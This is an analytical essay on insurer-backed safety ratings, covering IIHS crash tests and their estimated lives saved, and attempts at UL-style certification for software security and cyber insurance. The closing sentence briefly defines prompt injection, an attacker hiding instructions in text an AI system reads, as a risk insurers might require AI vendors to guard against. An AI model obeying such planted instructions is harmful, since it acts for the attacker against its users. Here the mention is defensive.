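IIHS is independent of carmakers but depends on insurers, who have their own interests. Solomon argued that insurers pushed for the bumper standard to cut their claims costs, and that the promised savings for consumers were a pretext. In January 1975, NHTSA cited studies of the bumpers' cost and weight when it proposed reducing the test speed to 2.5 miles an hour. IIHS opposed the change, and Solomon wrote that the agency backed down two months later under "heavy pressure" from the institute. IIHS says it does not lobby, but its research supported one side of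 a political dispute.

In 2007 General Motors raised a different objection, saying that a new series of IIHS bumper tests was about damage and was "really not an occupant safety issue," according to Insurance Journal's *Midsize Car Bumpers Do Little to Prevent Costly Damage* (2007). IIHS had not presented the tests as an occupant safety issue. Adrian Lund, then its president, said the whole purpose of a bumper was to keep damage away from headlights, hoods and other expensive parts. This is reasonable to test, because IIHS openly includes property damage in its mission and drivers also want smaller repair bills. General Motors was right that a good bumper score is weak evidence of whether a car will protect its passengers.

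The rest of the institute's work in the 1970s seems to have been aimed at protecting people rather than reducing repair bills. Its tests showed that fuel tanks could rupture and catch fire in rear-end crashes, and IIHS credits them with leading to stricter federal rules. Braun and colleagues estimated that fires accounted for only about 1% of road deaths. Airbags add to the price of a car and do nothing to protect its bodywork. Insurers still had a financial interest in this work because they pay for injuries, but here it matched the interest of the people in the car.

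Insurers do not pay for the equipment they recommend. LaHeist and Ichter added up the costs and savings over the life of a 1979 car, including the extra fuel burned because of the heavier bumpers. On their middle assumptions about weight, the front bumper saved the owner a net $44, while the rear bumper cost a net $46. Yet the bumper standard had reduced claims for rear bumper damage by about 10% per insured car. An earlier NHTSA assessment had estimated another $61 in savings from less inconvenience and fewer claims to settle. That would make the two bumpers together worthwhile, but LaHeist and Ichter could not confirm the figure. With or without those savings, insurers paid out less for rear bumper damage, while drivers paid for the heavier bumper and the extra fuel.

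## What the IIHS crash ratings changed, and how many lives they saved

In 1995 IIHS began rating new cars on crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. Insurers and drivers both wanted occupants to survive, whereas the institute's bumper tests had dealt with repair bills, where insurers could save money at drivers' expense. The ratings had no legal force, but by 2012 nearly every new model earned the top score in the first of these crash tests.

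Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimated in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* that better performance in the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. There is good evidence that the cars became safer, but it is much harder to say how many of those lives IIHS saved, because federal rules and government ratings were also changing the same cars.

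### Forty percent of a car against a barrier

The 1995 test imitates a head-on crash in which the fronts of two cars only partly overlap. A car hits a fixed barrier at 40 miles an hour, with 40% of its width striking on the driver's side. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2021) describes a barrier with a steel and concrete base weighing about 145 metric tons. Its honeycomb face crushes on impact, somewhat like the front of another car. IIHS's *Offset Barrier Crash Test Protocol* (1999) sets the same speed and overlap, so the rise in scores was not due to an easier crash.

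In the government's frontal test, NHTSA runs cars at 35 miles an hour into a rigid barrier that covers their full width, as Work Truck explains. This spreads the force over the whole front of the car. The IIHS test concentrates the force on one side, so the space around the driver is more likely to collapse.

A belted dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Its sensors record 32 measurements, which engineers group into the head and neck, the chest, and each leg and foot. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Guidelines for Rating Injury Measures* (2014) sets the limits for each rating. Engineers calculate a head injury score from how sharply the head accelerates over at most 15 milliseconds. A score up to 560 is good, up to 700 acceptable and up to 840 marginal. At 700, the risk of a severe injury is about 5%. Engineers rate each region by its worst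 measurement.

The dummy represents only one body in one position, so a shorter driver who sits closer to the wheel might die in a crash that the dummy comes through well. Engineers therefore also rate the car's structure. Under IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Guidelines for Rating Structural Performance* (2017), they measure how far seven points near the driver's knees and feet move toward the seat, and how much the door opening shrinks. They can lower the rating by one level if, for example, the footwell traps the dummy's feet.

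Finally, the engineers judge how well the belt and airbag controlled the dummy's movement, and add up the demerits. A good result normally adds none. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Weighting Principles for Vehicle Ratings* (2006) gives the usual demerits for the other results.

| Part of the evaluation | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 2 | 10 | 20 |
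| Head and neck | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Structure | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Belt, airbag and dummy movement | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Each leg and foot | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A car with 0 to 3 demerits is rated good overall, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 15 marginal, and 16 or more poor. A car with marginal results for its structure and the left leg, and good results for everything else, gets 8 demerits and is rated acceptable. A poor chest result would add 20 demerits, which is enough by itself for a poor rating.

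Buyers can use these ratings only to compare vehicles of similar weight, as IIHS's *Original moderate overlap front* points out. A small car with a good rating still offers less protection than a large one when the two collide.

### Crashes the first test missed

IIHS aimed its later tests at deaths that its first test did not address. The side test of 2003 imitated an SUV driving into the side of a car. According to IIHS's *Original side*, a 3,300-pound rig hit the driver's side of a car at 31 miles an hour, and the car carried dummies the size of a small woman in the front and back seats. The federal side test used a barrier only as high as an ordinary car's hood, although many vehicles on the road were SUVs and pickups, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years*. IIHS wanted carmakers to install side airbags and build car bodies that worked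 with them.

In the 2009 roof test, which addressed rollovers, a machine pressed an angled metal plate onto one side of the roof. To earn a good rating, the roof had to withstand four times the vehicle's weight before it crushed five inches, according to IIHS's *Roof strength*. The federal minimum, unchanged since 1973, was one and a half times the weight, as PropertyCasualty360's *One U.S. SUV Tests Well Under a New Roof Safety Standard* (2009) reported. IIHS had already compared roof strength with injury risk in real rollovers. Among 11 midsize SUVs, those with the strongest roofs had injury risks 39% to 57% lower than those with the weakest, according to Automotive Fleet.

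People were also still dying in frontal crashes in cars that had good ratings. In a 2009 IIHS study of such cars, nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats involved only a corner of the car. The institute introduced the small overlap test in 2012 to imitate these crashes. In the test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only 25% of its width. The force misses most of the car's main front structure and goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. IIHS tested only the driver's side at first and added the passenger's side in 2017.

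Scores rose after each launch. The table combines figures from Schumacher and colleagues, Jalopnik, Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* and IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

| Test | Share rated good at first | Share rated good later |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap, 1995 | under 20% | virtually all by 2012 |
| Side, 2003 | about 20% | about 90% by the 2012 model year |
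| Driver-side small overlap, 2012 | about 10% | virtually all by 2023 |

### Why carmakers responded

A carmaker can lose sales if buyers see a poor rating, or a film of the crash, and choose a competitor's car. IIHS also gives Top Safety Pick awards, which carmakers can advertise, and makes the requirements stricter over time. Between 2012 and mid-2016, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating in the small overlap test.

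Automakers face less pressure to improve a model already on sale, because rebuilding its body between redesigns is expensive. The 1996 Chevrolet Blazer earned a poor rating in the first test. IIHS (2026) applies that rating to Blazers built from 1995 to 2004, so Chevrolet kept selling a vehicle with a known weakness for years. Blazers built since the model returned in 2019 earn good ratings.

Buyers also have to care about what the test measures. Jalopnik describes bumper tests that IIHS began in about 2006. The repair bills outraged buyers but did little to change what they bought, so carmakers made few improvements and the institute moved on to other tests. IIHS had publicized its crash tests too, so the difference was probably that buyers would choose another car to protect their families, but not to avoid a repair bill that insurance might cover.

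Insurers could add to the pressure on carmakers by charging less for cars with good ratings, but HLDI already gives them each model's actual claims, which are a better basis for setting prices. A crash rating covers only injuries in a few kinds of crash, so it would help most with a new model that has no claims record. A car with a good rating can still be expensive to insure if its parts are expensive or it is often stolen. The crash ratings therefore put pressure on carmakers mainly through sales, whereas fire insurers charged building owners the surcharge directly.

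### Designing for the test

A carmaker that wants a good score has a reason to strengthen only what IIHS will test. In spring 2015, the crew cab version of Ford's F-150 pickup, the best-selling vehicle in the country, earned good ratings in every IIHS crash test. IIHS usually tests only the most popular body style, so it had not planned to test the extended cab. According to Gardner Web's *Ford F-150 Super Cab Scores Poorly in IIHS Safety Test*, it did so after the trade publication Automotive News noticed that the extended cab lacked "wheel blockers," bars on the frame that push the front wheels away from the cabin in a small overlap crash.

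The extended cab earned a marginal rating, with a poor score for its structure. The crash pushed the steering column back nearly 8 inches, close to the dummy's chest, according to IIHS (2015). Extended cabs made up 43% of the 2013 pickups in HLDI's database. NHTSA had given both cab versions five stars for front and side protection. Ford added the bars to the extended cab from the 2016 model year, and its rating rose to good, according to IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150*.

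In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches farther into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. Engineers could see that the RAV4 was built differently on its two sides once they removed the bumper cover. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides but also did much worse on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would not have been enough.

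Some difference between the sides is normal, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side and results vary a little from test to test. But the RAV4 did about equally well on both sides in the older moderate overlap test. Becky Mueller, an IIHS engineer, explained that carmakers sell many models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the moderate overlap test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides for it.

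IIHS was partly responsible for carmakers protecting drivers better than front passengers. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was reasonable, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty, but more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. The institute launched passenger-side ratings in 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award, as The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported. By 2023, nearly every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides.

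The 1995 frontal test had no dummy in the back seat, and IIHS did not add one until 2022. Only two of the first 15 small SUVs then tested earned a good rating and nine were rated poor, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*. IIHS acknowledges in *About our tests* that carmakers had not applied all of their front-seat improvements to the back.

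### How the 2026 study counted lives

Schumacher and colleagues matched vehicles in a federal census of fatal crashes on public roads to their IIHS ratings. For the front tests, they counted front-seat deaths in crashes where the first impact was at the front and a rollover was not the most harmful event. They counted deaths in side impacts for the side test and deaths in rollovers for the roof test.

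They then calculated deaths per registered vehicle, separately for vehicles rated good and for all other rated vehicles. The effectiveness of a good rating is the percentage by which the first rate falls below the second. To estimate the lives saved, they asked how many people would have died if the share of vehicles with a good rating had never risen. For the moderate overlap test they started from the share in 1999, because carmakers had needed time to respond to the program. The formula for each year is:

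Lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year, E is the effectiveness of a good rating, G is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating that year, and G₀ is that share at the start. The division is necessary because D is already lower than it would have been without the better cars.

In an invented example, a country has one million cars. Each year, 100 people die per million cars without a good rating and 80 die per million cars with one, so effectiveness is 20%. At the start, 10% of cars had a good rating, and now 60% do.

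| | Deaths in cars rated good | Deaths in other cars | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with 60% rated good | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| If the share had stayed at 10% | 8 | 90 | 98 |

The better cars saved 10 lives that year. The formula gives the same answer, because (88 × 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.88 = 10.

The real calculation treated people with and without seat belts separately.

| Test | Effectiveness, belted | Effectiveness, unbelted | Lives saved, belted | Lives saved, unbelted |
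|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 19% | 44% | 7,831 | 17,089 |
| Driver-side small overlap | 20% | 25% | 2,015 | 1,577 |
| Passenger-side small overlap | 3% | 16% | 39 | 146 |
| Side | 47% | 58% | 11,311 | 6,913 |
| Roof | 19% | 36% | 265 | 1,167 |

The three front tests account for 28,697 of the lives saved, the side test for 18,224 and the roof test for 1,432. These figures add up to one more than the published total because of rounding.

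### How much of the credit belongs to IIHS

The formula attributes the whole rise in good ratings to IIHS, which assumes that carmakers would have made no progress on these crashes without it. Schumacher and colleagues defend this assumption mainly on the basis of timing. The government began its own frontal crash ratings in 1978, so those ratings had years to influence designs before 1995. The government's side ratings also came several years before the IIHS side test. In addition to forces on the dummy, IIHS measured damage to the passenger compartment, which the government's ratings did not.

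These are good reasons to think IIHS made a difference, but they don't show that it deserves all the credit. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* credits the government's ratings with improving protection in full-width crashes, and a stronger front can help in other crashes too. Mueller's explanation of the RAV4's results shows that testers abroad also ran the moderate overlap test, which accounts for about half of the estimated lives saved. IIHS most clearly deserves credit for the small overlap improvements, since nobody else ran that test, but its two versions account for only about 8% of the total. NHTSA's researchers were more cautious in a 2024 study, and did not attribute saved lives to any testing program except the government's ratings in their first years, because other improvements to the same cars overlapped with the programs.

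New equipment is another complication. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, prevents some crashes, so it lowers deaths per registered vehicle even if the car's body is no stronger. Schumacher and colleagues tried four samples with different equipment requirements and got totals from 50,349 to 55,149 before separating people by belt use. The sample they chose gave a middle estimate, but it required stability control and side airbags only from the 2008 model year, so older cars without them could still make the good ratings look more effective than they were.

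People who buy the better-rated cars may also differ from other buyers. The study did not adjust for drivers' age and sex or for vehicle weight. NHTSA (1994) adjusted for all three when it checked its own crash scores against real deaths. If half of the difference in the invented example came from more careful drivers, the better cars would have saved about 5 lives instead of 10.

Seat belt use raises a similar problem. People in cars with lower ratings wore belts less often, which is why Schumacher and colleagues separated belted from unbelted people. But registration records do not show who wears a belt. Dividing unbelted deaths by all registered vehicles gives lower-rated cars a higher death rate partly because more of their occupants are unbelted. That would overstate the benefit of a good rating for unbelted people and understate it for belted people.

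The results fit this pattern, with higher effectiveness for unbelted people in all five tests, even though the dummy in the front tests wears a belt. The roof test has a better explanation, since a strong roof helps keep unbelted people from being thrown out. If the moderate overlap rating were 19% effective for unbelted people, as it is for belted people, the formula would give roughly 5,100 to 7,400 unbelted people saved for that test instead of 17,089, and the overall total would fall to between 36,000 and 39,000. The true correction is probably smaller, because the figure for belted people would rise.

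Other choices made the estimate too low. The study left out improvements to unrated vehicles and deaths where nobody had recorded belt use. It also treated the spread of side airbags as a separate influence, though IIHS had probably encouraged it.

### What earlier studies found

Comparing two cars in the same crash avoids much of the uncertainty about how often different owners crash. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined head-on crashes between similar vehicles, one rated good and the other poor in the moderate overlap test. The driver of the vehicle rated good had 74% lower odds of dying, with a margin of error from 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes, the difference was 34%, which was not statistically significant. According to Jalopnik, a later IIHS analysis of 14 years of crashes found that the risk of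 dying in a head-on crash was 46% lower for drivers of vehicles rated good.

The evidence is strongest for the side test. In *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, Teoh and Lund (2011) looked only at vehicles with side airbags for the driver's head and torso, so the airbags alone cannot explain their results. After adjusting for driver age and sex and for vehicle type and weight, they found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Drivers of better-rated vehicles were also less likely to die in other kinds of crash. Teoh and Lund attribute this to stronger passenger compartments, but it could also reflect differences between drivers that the adjustments missed.

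The small overlap result is weaker. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that, compared with drivers of vehicles rated poor, drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash, and drivers of vehicles rated acceptable were 11% less likely. IIHS points out that federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include all frontal crashes. The effect on small overlap crashes alone could be much larger. If they caused a quarter of the frontal crash deaths and the new designs helped only in those crashes, a 12% overall reduction would mean that the designs prevented about half of the small overlap deaths.

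The 2026 study's effectiveness figures for the same test were 20% and 25%. These are about twice as high as 12%, though Schumacher and colleagues call them slightly higher. They should have been lower than 12%, because the 2026 study compared vehicles rated good with all others, including those rated acceptable, which were nearly as safe. Using 12% in the formula would reduce the estimate of lives saved by the driver-side test from 3,592 to roughly 1,700 to 2,000. This would barely change the overall total, but the gap between the effectiveness figures suggests that deaths per registered vehicle can exaggerate the effect of a rating.

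IIHS researchers carried out all of these studies using the institute's own ratings, and both they and their funders have a reason to want good results. But they also published the weak result for the small overlap test, and the institute revealed that its driver-side test had improved protection less for passengers than for drivers. Safer designs probably saved tens of thousands of lives. IIHS probably deserves a large share of the credit, but nobody has separated its contribution from those of the government and foreign testers.

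### A 900-fold return?

IIHS says its testing program produced "a nearly 900-fold return on investment." The estimated benefits of $538 billion are 897 times the $600 million that insurers contributed. The benefits are the number of lives saved each year multiplied by the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which is what society would pay to prevent one death. That value rose from $2.7 million in 1999 to $13.7 million in 2024. Raising or lowering it by 40% gives a return of between 538 and 1,255 times the cost.

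The cost side leaves out much more. Carmakers paid for engineering, stronger materials and extra equipment, and car buyers presumably paid much of that in higher prices. To use invented figures, if carmakers built 400 million vehicles and spent an extra $100 on each, the cost would be about $40 billion. The return would fall to about 13 times the cost, which would still be an excellent result for society.

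The insurers gained whatever they saved on claims, which the study did not estimate. The $538 billion is based on the value of a statistical life, which is not money that anyone collects. Together, the member insurers contributed an average of about $23 million a year over the 26 years, and they would not need to avoid many claims to recover that amount.

### When the roof test ended

Once nearly every car has a good rating, a test no longer helps buyers choose or gives carmakers a reason to improve. IIHS usually responds by making the test harder. In 2021 it raised the weight of the barrier in its side test to nearly 4,200 pounds and the speed to 37 miles an hour, which according to IIHS gave the crash 82% more energy.

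IIHS ended its roof test in 2022 because virtually all vehicles earned good ratings and the federal standard had become stricter. NHTSA had doubled the force a roof must withstand, from 1.5 to 3 times the vehicle's weight. IIHS calls the new standard similar to its own requirement for a good rating, but a roof that withstood 3 times the vehicle's weight would have earned only a marginal rating from IIHS, as Schumacher and colleagues note. The federal test may still be harder to pass than that comparison suggests because, unlike the federal test, the IIHS test covered only one side of the roof and had no headroom requirement.

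The federal rule now protects buyers from the weakest roofs, including those who never look at ratings. But a carmaker that wanted to save weight could probably build a weaker roof than IIHS used to reward, without breaking the law or losing an award.

### Automatic braking and partial automation

In 2013 IIHS began testing whether cars could brake by themselves to avoid hitting another vehicle. A technician drove each car toward a stationary target at 12 and 25 miles an hour. In March 2016 IIHS and NHTSA announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market had agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new passenger vehicles by September 2022. The agreement was voluntary, but all 20 had met it by the end of 2023. By 2022, when IIHS retired the test, virtually all new vehicles earned one of the top two braking ratings, which Jalopnik credits partly to the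 agreement.

The carmakers had promised to install basic automatic braking, which does not prevent every crash, so IIHS introduced a harder test with higher speeds, a motorcycle and a semitrailer. More than 70% of the 85 vehicles it evaluated from the 2025 model year earned good or acceptable ratings, as did more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested by March 2026. In 2024 the government followed the voluntary agreement with an NHTSA rule that would require automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on new passenger vehicles from September 2029.

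Partial automation controls a car's steering and speed while the driver supervises. In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in these systems, covering 14 of them. It checked, among other things, whether a system detected when drivers looked away or took their hands off the wheel, and how it responded if they ignored its warnings. IIHS rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

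IIHS's ratings of partial automation safeguards have less evidence behind them than its crash tests do. IIHS had linked good side ratings to fewer deaths, but it had found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes and had no comparable evidence that better safeguards saved lives. A carmaker can also use a software update to change a system's warnings after IIHS has rated it, but not to change the strength of a roof.

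## Attempts to build an Underwriters Laboratories for software security

Software updates caused trouble for certifiers long before IIHS rated partial automation. Since 1999, computer security specialists have proposed or built several bodies that resemble UL. Their record is the closest precedent for applying the UL model to AI, because AI systems are also software that developers often change after release. Three insurers that judged security products together in 2019, CFC, Munich Re and Beazley, now sell or assess cover for AI, according to the CSIS paper.

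### A proposal from hackers

In January 1999, Tan's *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* proposed a testing body for computer security products. Tan belonged to L0pht Heavy Industries, a group of hackers who published their findings about insecure products. The record of a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing (*S. Hrg. 105-609*) lists several L0pht members, including Tan, as witnesses.

Tan complained mainly that buyers could not check sellers' claims. Some sellers advertised the latest encryption in products that did not encrypt anything. An organization called ICSA already certified security products, but Tan objected that it let products inherit their certification instead of treating certification as a continuing process.

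Tan preferred the way UL tested safes. UL gave skilled safecrackers a sample, a list of permitted tools and a time limit. A safe rated TL-30 had to withstand 30 minutes of attack without torches or explosives, so buyers learned much more from the rating than from the word "secure." Each new version of a safe needed a new listing. American insurers then decided what rating they required to insure a given amount of money inside a safe.

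UL also dealt with poor installation by listing companies that installed burglar alarms and spot-checking their work. An installer that skimped could lose its listing. Tan thought computer security needed something similar, because even the best product is of little use if someone sets it up badly.

Tan saw two problems. First, hacking is harder to notice than safecracking, because a burglar leaves a broken safe while a hacker usually copies data and leaves the originals in place. A hacker who goes unnoticed has unlimited time, so a rating based on how many minutes a product resists attack means little. Second, insurers were not pressing anyone to buy certified products. Companies preferred to absorb their losses quietly because the publicity would cost them more than the break-in. Tan suggested that this might change if companies became legally liable for the personal information they stored.

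### Why software resists a one-time pass

The next year, Berinato (2000) reported in *A UL-type seal for security?* that many people in the industry wanted such a body, but advised readers not to expect its labels soon. Then the newly formed Center for Internet Security planned to rate network products from 1 to 10. In *Cyber Underwriters Lab?*, Schneier (2001) called this a bad idea, "not now, and possibly not ever."

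One reason is that attackers adapt to get around a product's defenses, while electrical fires do not. Safecracking tools change slowly, but people constantly find new ways to break into software, and others can then easily copy the method. Schneier imagines a server with a rating of 10 because it has no known weaknesses. If someone then publishes a flaw that lets attackers in easily, the rating becomes misleading even though the server hasn't changed.

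The vendor then releases a patch, which changes the product. If a certifier required companies to consult it first, as UL did with changes to a listed switch, customers would remain exposed while they waited for its approval. If it let the old certificate cover the patched version, the certificate would apply to code that nobody had tested. Testing every version would avoid both problems, but Schneier estimated that testing any product of reasonable size would cost millions of dollars and still guarantee nothing.

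Safety also depends on how customers use the product. Schneier thought the biggest problem with firewalls, which filter network traffic, was how people configured them. A laboratory tests a firewall in isolation, but each customer connects it to different equipment, and secure components can fail when they work together. UL's early label had a similar limit, since it didn't ensure that people kept oily rags away from a switch.

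These are strong objections to a seal that means "secure," but they matter less for narrower claims. A laboratory can check whether a given version of a program encrypts data as advertised, or whether its maker has promised to release patches for five years. Schneier still expected the insurance industry to drive network security eventually, and thought some kind of independent testing would then be inevitable.

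### A software laboratory and a UL standard

Peiter Zatko, a L0pht member known as Mudge, later founded the Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL) with Sarah Zatko, a former mathematician at the National Security Agency. The Intercept's *A Famed Hacker Is Grading Thousands of Programs* (2016) reported that UL had partly inspired their method. The lab scored programs so that buyers could compare, for example, web browsers. In this respect its scores were closer to IIHS's ratings, or to UL's graded ratings for safes, than to UL's ordinary pass-or-fail mark.

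In CFR's *Q&A Peiter Zatko aka Mudge*, Zatko said that people had begun to care about security but could not tell good products from bad ones. Some of the least secure software on the market was security software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a feasibility study. In 2017, DARPA gave the lab more money to examine the software in household and other connected devices, according to CITL. Boing Boing (2017) reported that the lab also helped Consumer Reports and two other organizations write a testing standard for digital products.

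The lab had government funding, so it did not have to rely on fees from the companies it graded. But insurers and city inspectors did not look for its scores as they had for UL's label, so a low score threatened only a vendor's reputation. It is unclear how many buyers used the scores, or whether the lab was still grading software in 2026.

UL published cybersecurity standards, the UL 2900 series, in 2016. Manufacturers had been paying for UL's testing for almost a century by then, so the standards were not a new attempt by insurers. ABI Research's *The White House Launches U.S. Cyber Trust Mark Under FCC Purview* lists UL 2900 among the existing standards compatible with the technical baseline for a federal security label. Manufacturers that already met those standards would find it relatively easy to apply for the label. This suggests that UL 2900 had some users, but it does not show how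 many, or whether certified products suffered fewer break-ins.

### Eight insurers vote on security products

Insurers came closer to UL's original arrangement in 2019, when the insurance broker Marsh started Cyber Catalyst, a program in which eight large cyber insurers jointly assessed security products. According to Marsh (2019), vendors submitted more than 150 products and services, and the insurers chose 17, or at most about 11%. By comparison, about half of the products that UL tested in its early years passed.

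The insurers looked closely at the products they thought merited review, and vendors demonstrated them. Each insurer voted separately and a product needed six of the eight votes, so vendors had little chance of winning approval by pleasing one insurer. Marsh's *Cyber Catalyst Designated Solutions 2019* (2019) adds that Microsoft gave technical advice but, like Marsh, had no vote. Vendor demonstrations are a much weaker test than trying to break the product, as UL's engineers did with switches and safes.

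The reward was also vague. Customers that used a designated product "may be considered" for better terms on individually negotiated policies, according to Claims Journal's *17 Cybersecurity Products the Cyber Insurance Industry Says Are Worthwhile* (2019). Forrester's *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses* criticized the program for not indicating how far premiums would fall. A nineteenth-century factory owner could look up the surcharge for a stovepipe and decide whether to replace it, but a company considering one of the 17 products could not look up a corresponding discount. Marsh also warned in a brochure that the designation was "not a guarantee of performance."

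In January 2021 Marsh announced a second list, of 15 vendors, according to Insurance Journal's *Marsh Unveils 15 Cybersecurity Vendors Insurers Rate Most Effective* (2021). It appears to be the most recent. The program showed that competing insurers could agree on how to judge products, which is one of the harder parts of copying UL. But the insurers did not commit to charging lower premiums to customers who used the chosen products, or to requiring customers to use any of them.

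### A federal label that no product carries yet

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices, such as baby monitors and home security cameras. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls the program, and private label administrators are to certify the products. Buyers will be able to scan a code on the label to reach a public registry of security information, according to the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024).

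The government does not pay for the work. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) explains that the administrators must share the costs of a lead administrator, which recommends standards and test procedures. UL Solutions was the first lead administrator. The dates below come mainly from that notice and from the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026).

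| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Biden administration announces the label |
| March 2024 | The FCC adopts the framework |
| December 2024 | The FCC chooses UL Solutions as lead administrator |
| June 2025 | The FCC pauses the program over UL's ties to China |
| December 2025 | UL Solutions withdraws |
| April 2026 | The FCC chooses the ioXt Alliance, a nonprofit, as the new lead |
| October 2026 | The FCC asks for comments on the label, renewals and later checks |

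Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reported that the FCC was concerned about UL's testing sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm. The dispute was about national security, so it is not evidence that UL's tests were poor or that software cannot be certified. Before UL left, it had sent the FCC a first set of recommendations.

By early December 2026 no device could carry the label. Under the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026), administrators with conditional approval cannot certify anything until they are accredited. The FCC still has to decide which security controls a device needs and how laboratories will test them. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes that labeled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber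 Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

The FCC also has to decide how long a pass should last. An advisory committee proposed five years because more frequent renewals would burden manufacturers. The FCC's security bureau prefers three, and worries that after five years a label could leave buyers with outdated protection, as Nextgov reported in *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). By Schneier's reasoning, even three years is far too long, because a rating can become obsolete within weeks. But the label is meant to make a narrower claim than his ratings. The registry will list how long the manufacturer promises security support, which remains useful to know after someone discovers a new flaw. The FCC is also considering checking cameras, baby monitors and children's products more often after they go on sale.

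Manufacturers may still decide that the label is not worth the trouble. The FCC did not protect participants from lawsuits, so a company could still face claims over what it tells buyers about security. The FCC expects the label to help sales, but it will not know whether it does until labeled products are in front of shoppers.

### What cyber insurers did instead

The legal liability that Tan had hoped for began in 2002, when California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information. People who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began to sell policies that covered the legal costs. By 2015, the average breached company in one survey spent $1.07 million on lawyers and $170,000 on notifying people.

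In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use claims data to learn which precautions worked, then offer discounts to customers who adopted them. Insurers renewed policies every year, so they could update their requirements much faster than Congress could pass a law.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but "does little to actually strengthen their cybersecurity."

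Data on cyberattacks was incomplete because companies did not have to report most kinds of attack and had good reasons to keep quiet. Insurers saw their own customers' claims, but those records often omitted which precautions had been in place. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers whom insurers supplied to manage an incident sometimes did not want that information written down, in case it helped someone sue.

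Insurers also found it hard to judge a customer's security. Most relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether the company used multi-factor authentication. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. An insurer that asked for a technical inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that asked for less. Most insurers therefore based premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

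A jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In 2019, eight of the leading cyber insurers were choosing products for Cyber Catalyst. Their surprise suggests that their knowledge of the risk was still limited, though it does not mean that the products failed.

This account convincingly explains why insurers had trouble rewarding good security. It is weaker evidence about how much security improved overall, because neither article compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Insurance could have led some companies to take precautions even if those precautions rarely earned them a discount.

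Schwarcz and Wolff expect many of the same problems with AI. Companies do not have to report most AI incidents, and if a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, neither the victim nor the insurer may know. Few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system. A flaw in one widely used model could also affect many customers at once, as a flaw in Windows could. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and may be common enough for insurers to learn from. For most other AI systems, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests, though they accept that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

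### Did insurers spread multi-factor authentication?

The best-known counterexample is multi-factor authentication. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers with making it standard. Trout uses it to argue that insurers can influence customers without precise prices, because an insurer that can't tell how much a precaution reduces risk can still refuse to cover anyone who lacks it. Trout suggests that insurers could treat AI vendors the same way, for example by requiring protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text an AI system reads.

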